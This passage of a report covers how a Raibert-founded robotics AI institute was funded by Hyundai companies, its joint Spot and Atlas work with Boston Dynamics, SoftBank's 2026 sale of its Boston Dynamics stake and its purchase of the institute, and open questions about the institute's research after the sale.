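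Nakajima and colleagues thank both Raibert and Hodgins for comments on their paper, so the team has the attention of the Institute's leaders. The team also questions one of the industry's favourite reasons for building robots, so the paper is not an advertisement for them. A robot that the Institute redesigned or a project that it dropped because of the team's findings would be better evidence of the team's influence.

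## How is the Institute tied to Boston Dynamics, Hyundai and SoftBank?

The Institute and Boston Dynamics are separate companies, both founded by Raibert. Hyundai Motor Group controlled both until 2026, when it bought SoftBank's last shares in Boston Dynamics and sold the Institute to SoftBank.

### Who paid for the Institute

Most of the "more than $400 million" that Hyundai Motor Group (2022) announced at the launch came from the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis. Together they put in $424 million, according to Sung's *Hyundai Motor Group Establishes Robot AI Research Institute and Global SW Center*. The amounts in won and the three companies' stakes come from disclosures reported in Hwang's *Hyundai Motor, Kia, and Hyundai Mobis Establish 'Boston Dynamics AI'*. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate implied by the $424 million total.

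| Shareholder | Investment in won | Approximate dollars | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor | 275.9 billion | $212 million | 47.5% |
| Kia | 165.6 billion | $127 million | 28.5% |
| Hyundai Mobis | 110.4 billion | $85 million | 19.0% |
| Boston Dynamics (estimate) | 29 billion | $22 million | 5.0% |

Hyundai did not disclose how much Boston Dynamics invested (Kim, 2022, *Hyundai to set up AI robotics R&D center near Boston*). But Hyundai Motor said the four companies would together buy all the shares, and the other three stakes add up to 95%, leaving 5% for Boston Dynamics. If Boston Dynamics paid the same price per share as the others, its stake cost about $22 million and the Institute started with about $446 million. Boston Dynamics would therefore have paid for very little of the research, although it stood to benefit from it.

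The initial investment of $424 million had run out by September 2026, according to several sources in a Robot Report article that Le Fil Robotique summarised. The Institute therefore spent roughly $100 million a year in the about four years after its launch. The true figure could be higher, since the money may have run out before September and the Institute may have had other income.

Hyundai called the Institute "research-first" but planned for it to help fund itself eventually. Sung reported that in the medium to long term the Institute was to earn its own revenue by selling an AI platform for robots. It is unclear how far the Institute got with the platform. A Hyundai official also expected the Institute's work to help the group's businesses outside robotics.

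Hyundai seemed to be taking a closer interest in the Institute in 2025. That May, the boards of Hyundai Motor and Hyundai Mobis cleared the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, to become a director of the Institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chung Euisun to Personally Oversee U.S. Robotics and AI Institute*. A Hyundai official called this a preliminary step towards setting up a board, which suggests that the Institute had worked for almost three years without a full one. Chung had also spent 280 billion won of his own money on a 20% stake in Boston Dynamics. The newspaper saw his new role as an effort to follow the research closely and expected it to benefit Boston Dynamics. Hyundai agreed to sell the Institute little more than a year later.

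### Joint work on Spot and Atlas

The Institute helped Boston Dynamics develop the Spot Reinforcement Learning Researcher Kit, released in 2024. Normally, a customer's program sets where Spot goes and how fast, and Boston Dynamics' controller determines how the legs move. The kit lets researchers replace that controller with their own policy, as Miller and colleagues did in their running experiments. The kit gave the Institute a well-built robot to experiment on, and the results showed Boston Dynamics how much more its hardware could do.

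In February 2025 the two organisations agreed to do similar work on Atlas, using a shared training pipeline. Such a pipeline is the software used to train a skill in simulation and transfer it to the real robot. It typically includes a model of the robot's body and motors, the rewards, the learning algorithm and the tests a policy must pass before it is tried on the robot. Sharing one avoids duplicated work, and when one team corrects an error in the simulated motors, the other team's policies benefit too.

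Boston Dynamics (2025) listed three objectives. The teams wanted agile movements to transfer more reliably from simulation to the real robot. They also wanted Atlas to operate things such as doors and levers while moving, and to use its whole body for running and handling heavy objects.

Boston Dynamics supplied the robot and the software for programming it. The Institute contributed its research on reinforcement learning, though Boston Dynamics also had its own specialists in the subject. The partners did not publish a detailed division of labour. The project let the Institute's researchers work on what Raibert called "arguably the most sophisticated humanoid robot available". He also hoped it would make teaching a humanoid new skills quicker.

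The first results appeared in a March 2025 video, in which Atlas walked like a person, used its arms to stand up, did handstands and breakdanced. The Asia Business Daily reported that the movements came from motion capture and animation, which gave the robot examples to imitate, much as the reference movement did for the bicycle robot's flip.

The video came out only weeks after the project officially began, so the teams had probably done much of the work beforehand. It is relevant mainly to the objective on agile movement, and it doesn't show how often Atlas fell. The partners also promised publications, which would be better evidence if they included success rates. In July 2026, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said that Atlas had lifted and carried a 23-kilogram refrigerator. The partners had this kind of heavy work in mind, but Hyundai did not say whether the Institute had contributed to it.

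### Boston Dynamics' other research partner

Boston Dynamics has had other partners on Atlas besides the Institute. In October 2024, Boston Dynamics (2024) announced an agreement with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a laboratory that belongs to one of Hyundai's main competitors. TRI develops what it calls Large Behavior Models, large neural networks that learn many tasks from examples and control a robot's movements based on camera images and instructions in ordinary language.

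For this project, people control Atlas remotely while it does tasks that need both hands, and the researchers train the models on the recorded data. They then test, in simulation and on the robot, whether a model already trained on many tasks can learn a new one quickly. The two teams also planned to study how people interact with humanoids and how to make a convincing case that the robots are safe. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics and Russ Tedrake of TRI were to lead the work together.

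In 2022 Raibert wanted a robot that could learn a factory job from a person, and this work is closer to that than the Institute's work on Atlas is. Learning from people steering the robot's arms is still easier than learning by watching, because the recordings already contain the movements the robot should make. Even so, Boston Dynamics went to a rival carmaker's laboratory for work that overlaps with cognitive AI, the first research area on the Institute's list. It may have chosen TRI simply because TRI was ahead. TRI's researchers had done pioneering work on diffusion policy, which generates a robot's movements much as some AI systems generate pictures. But the agreement suggests that Boston Dynamics did not see the Institute as its main research department.

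### SoftBank sells its last shares in Boston Dynamics

SoftBank bought Boston Dynamics from Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2017. SoftBank agreed in 2020 to sell 80% of the company to Hyundai, and Boston Dynamics (2021) announced on 21 June 2021 that Hyundai had taken control. The deal valued the whole company at $1.1 billion, according to Le Fil Robotique.

SoftBank kept a minority stake in Boston Dynamics and a put option, which let it require Hyundai to buy its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). The option was due to expire on 20 July 2026. By then SoftBank's stake had fallen to 9.65%, because Boston Dynamics had issued new shares to raise money and Hyundai had invested more.

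In June 2026, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that SoftBank wanted to exercise the option and that Hyundai would pay $325 million. Hyundai Motor Group confirmed on 16 July that SoftBank had exercised it, but gave no price. Nam put the value at about 500 billion won, or roughly $337 million at the exchange rate in the article, which is consistent with the earlier figure.

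A price of $325 million for 9.65% values all of Boston Dynamics at about $3.4 billion, three times its value in the 2021 deal. Some securities firms had valued it at up to 100 trillion won, or about $67 billion. SoftBank would probably not have sold at a twentieth of that if it had believed the highest estimates and expected a stock market listing soon. Nam reported that investors also took the sale as a sign that a listing was not close. SoftBank also faced a deadline, and without the option it would have had a small stake in a private company that Hyundai controlled, which could have been hard to sell.

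Hyundai had more immediate plans for Boston Dynamics than for the Institute. According to Stanciuc, Atlas had gone into commercial production, Hyundai was due to receive all the robots made in the near term, and the two companies planned a factory that could build 30,000 humanoids a year. Hyundai Motor Group expects Atlas to start putting parts in order for assembly at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, and to assemble components by 2030. The Institute's research has no comparable timetable.

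### SoftBank buys the Institute

In September 2026, The Robot Report wrote that SoftBank had agreed to buy the Institute from Hyundai. The deal was under review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of government agencies that examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. The Institute already had a foreign owner, but the sale would transfer its technology from a South Korean company to a Japanese one. It was unclear at the time how far the review had progressed.

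The Robot Report wrote in November that the purchase was complete. The companies did not disclose the price, and SoftBank declined to comment. The completion suggests that the committee approved the deal or at least did not stop it, though it may have set conditions. These details come from two summaries by Le Fil Robotique, which uses AI to summarise other outlets' articles and publishes the results without human review. Both summaries rely on a single outlet. The sale itself seems fairly certain, but the finer details are less so.

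Before the sale, The Investor reported that Hyundai might swap the Institute for SoftBank's shares in Boston Dynamics. The outcome looks much like a swap, since SoftBank has the Institute and Hyundai has the shares, but the two deals may have been separate. A very low price for the Institute would suggest that Hyundai used it as part of the payment for the shares.

The purchase fits SoftBank's wider investment in robotics. Its other investments include the warehouse automation companies Symbotic and AutoStore, the humanoid maker 1X Technologies, and Skild AI, which builds general-purpose AI models for robots. In October 2025, SoftBank agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* presents the company's robotics investments as a step towards "the realization of ASI" (artificial superintelligence,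 or AI far more capable than people). This goal is much more ambitious than the one Raibert gave the Institute.

ABB would bring SoftBank a large factory robot business with about 7,000 employees, but Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in China in November 2026. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, cited a Financial Times report that the regulators were worried about companies sending robotics data abroad and using it to train AI models. SoftBank and ABB said they were still discussing the deal. If it fails, SoftBank will have fewer robots of its own to use the Institute's research on.

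### Raibert, research freedom and Atlas after the sale

SoftBank has not said publicly whether Raibert will stay in charge. He has worked under its ownership before, since he was running Boston Dynamics when SoftBank bought it in 2017. Le Fil Robotique describes the new purchase as restoring the link between Raibert and SoftBank, but doesn't say what his role will be.

It is also unclear whether the Institute will keep its independence and research priorities. At its past rate of spending, it would need about $100 million a year, less than 2% of what SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB's robotics business. SoftBank could presumably afford this but might want quicker results in return. For example, the Institute's research on learning and simulation could be useful to Skild AI. Neither has announced any joint work, but a request to help with another company's product would show how much freedom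 the researchers still have.

The future of the Atlas agreement is just as uncertain. When Boston Dynamics announced the project, it gave no end date and did not say what would happen if either partner changed owners. While Hyundai controlled both organisations, it had little reason to worry about sharing the software that trains Atlas. Now the Institute's owner also backs 1X, whose humanoids could compete with Atlas, so Hyundai may want to restrict what the Institute's researchers can see. It could still decide that their help is worth the risk, as Boston Dynamics evidently did when it agreed to work with Toyota's laboratory.

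The Institute's research on Spot should be easier to continue. Boston Dynamics sells Spot commercially and has already released the kit for training it, so the researchers may not need a special agreement to keep using the robot.
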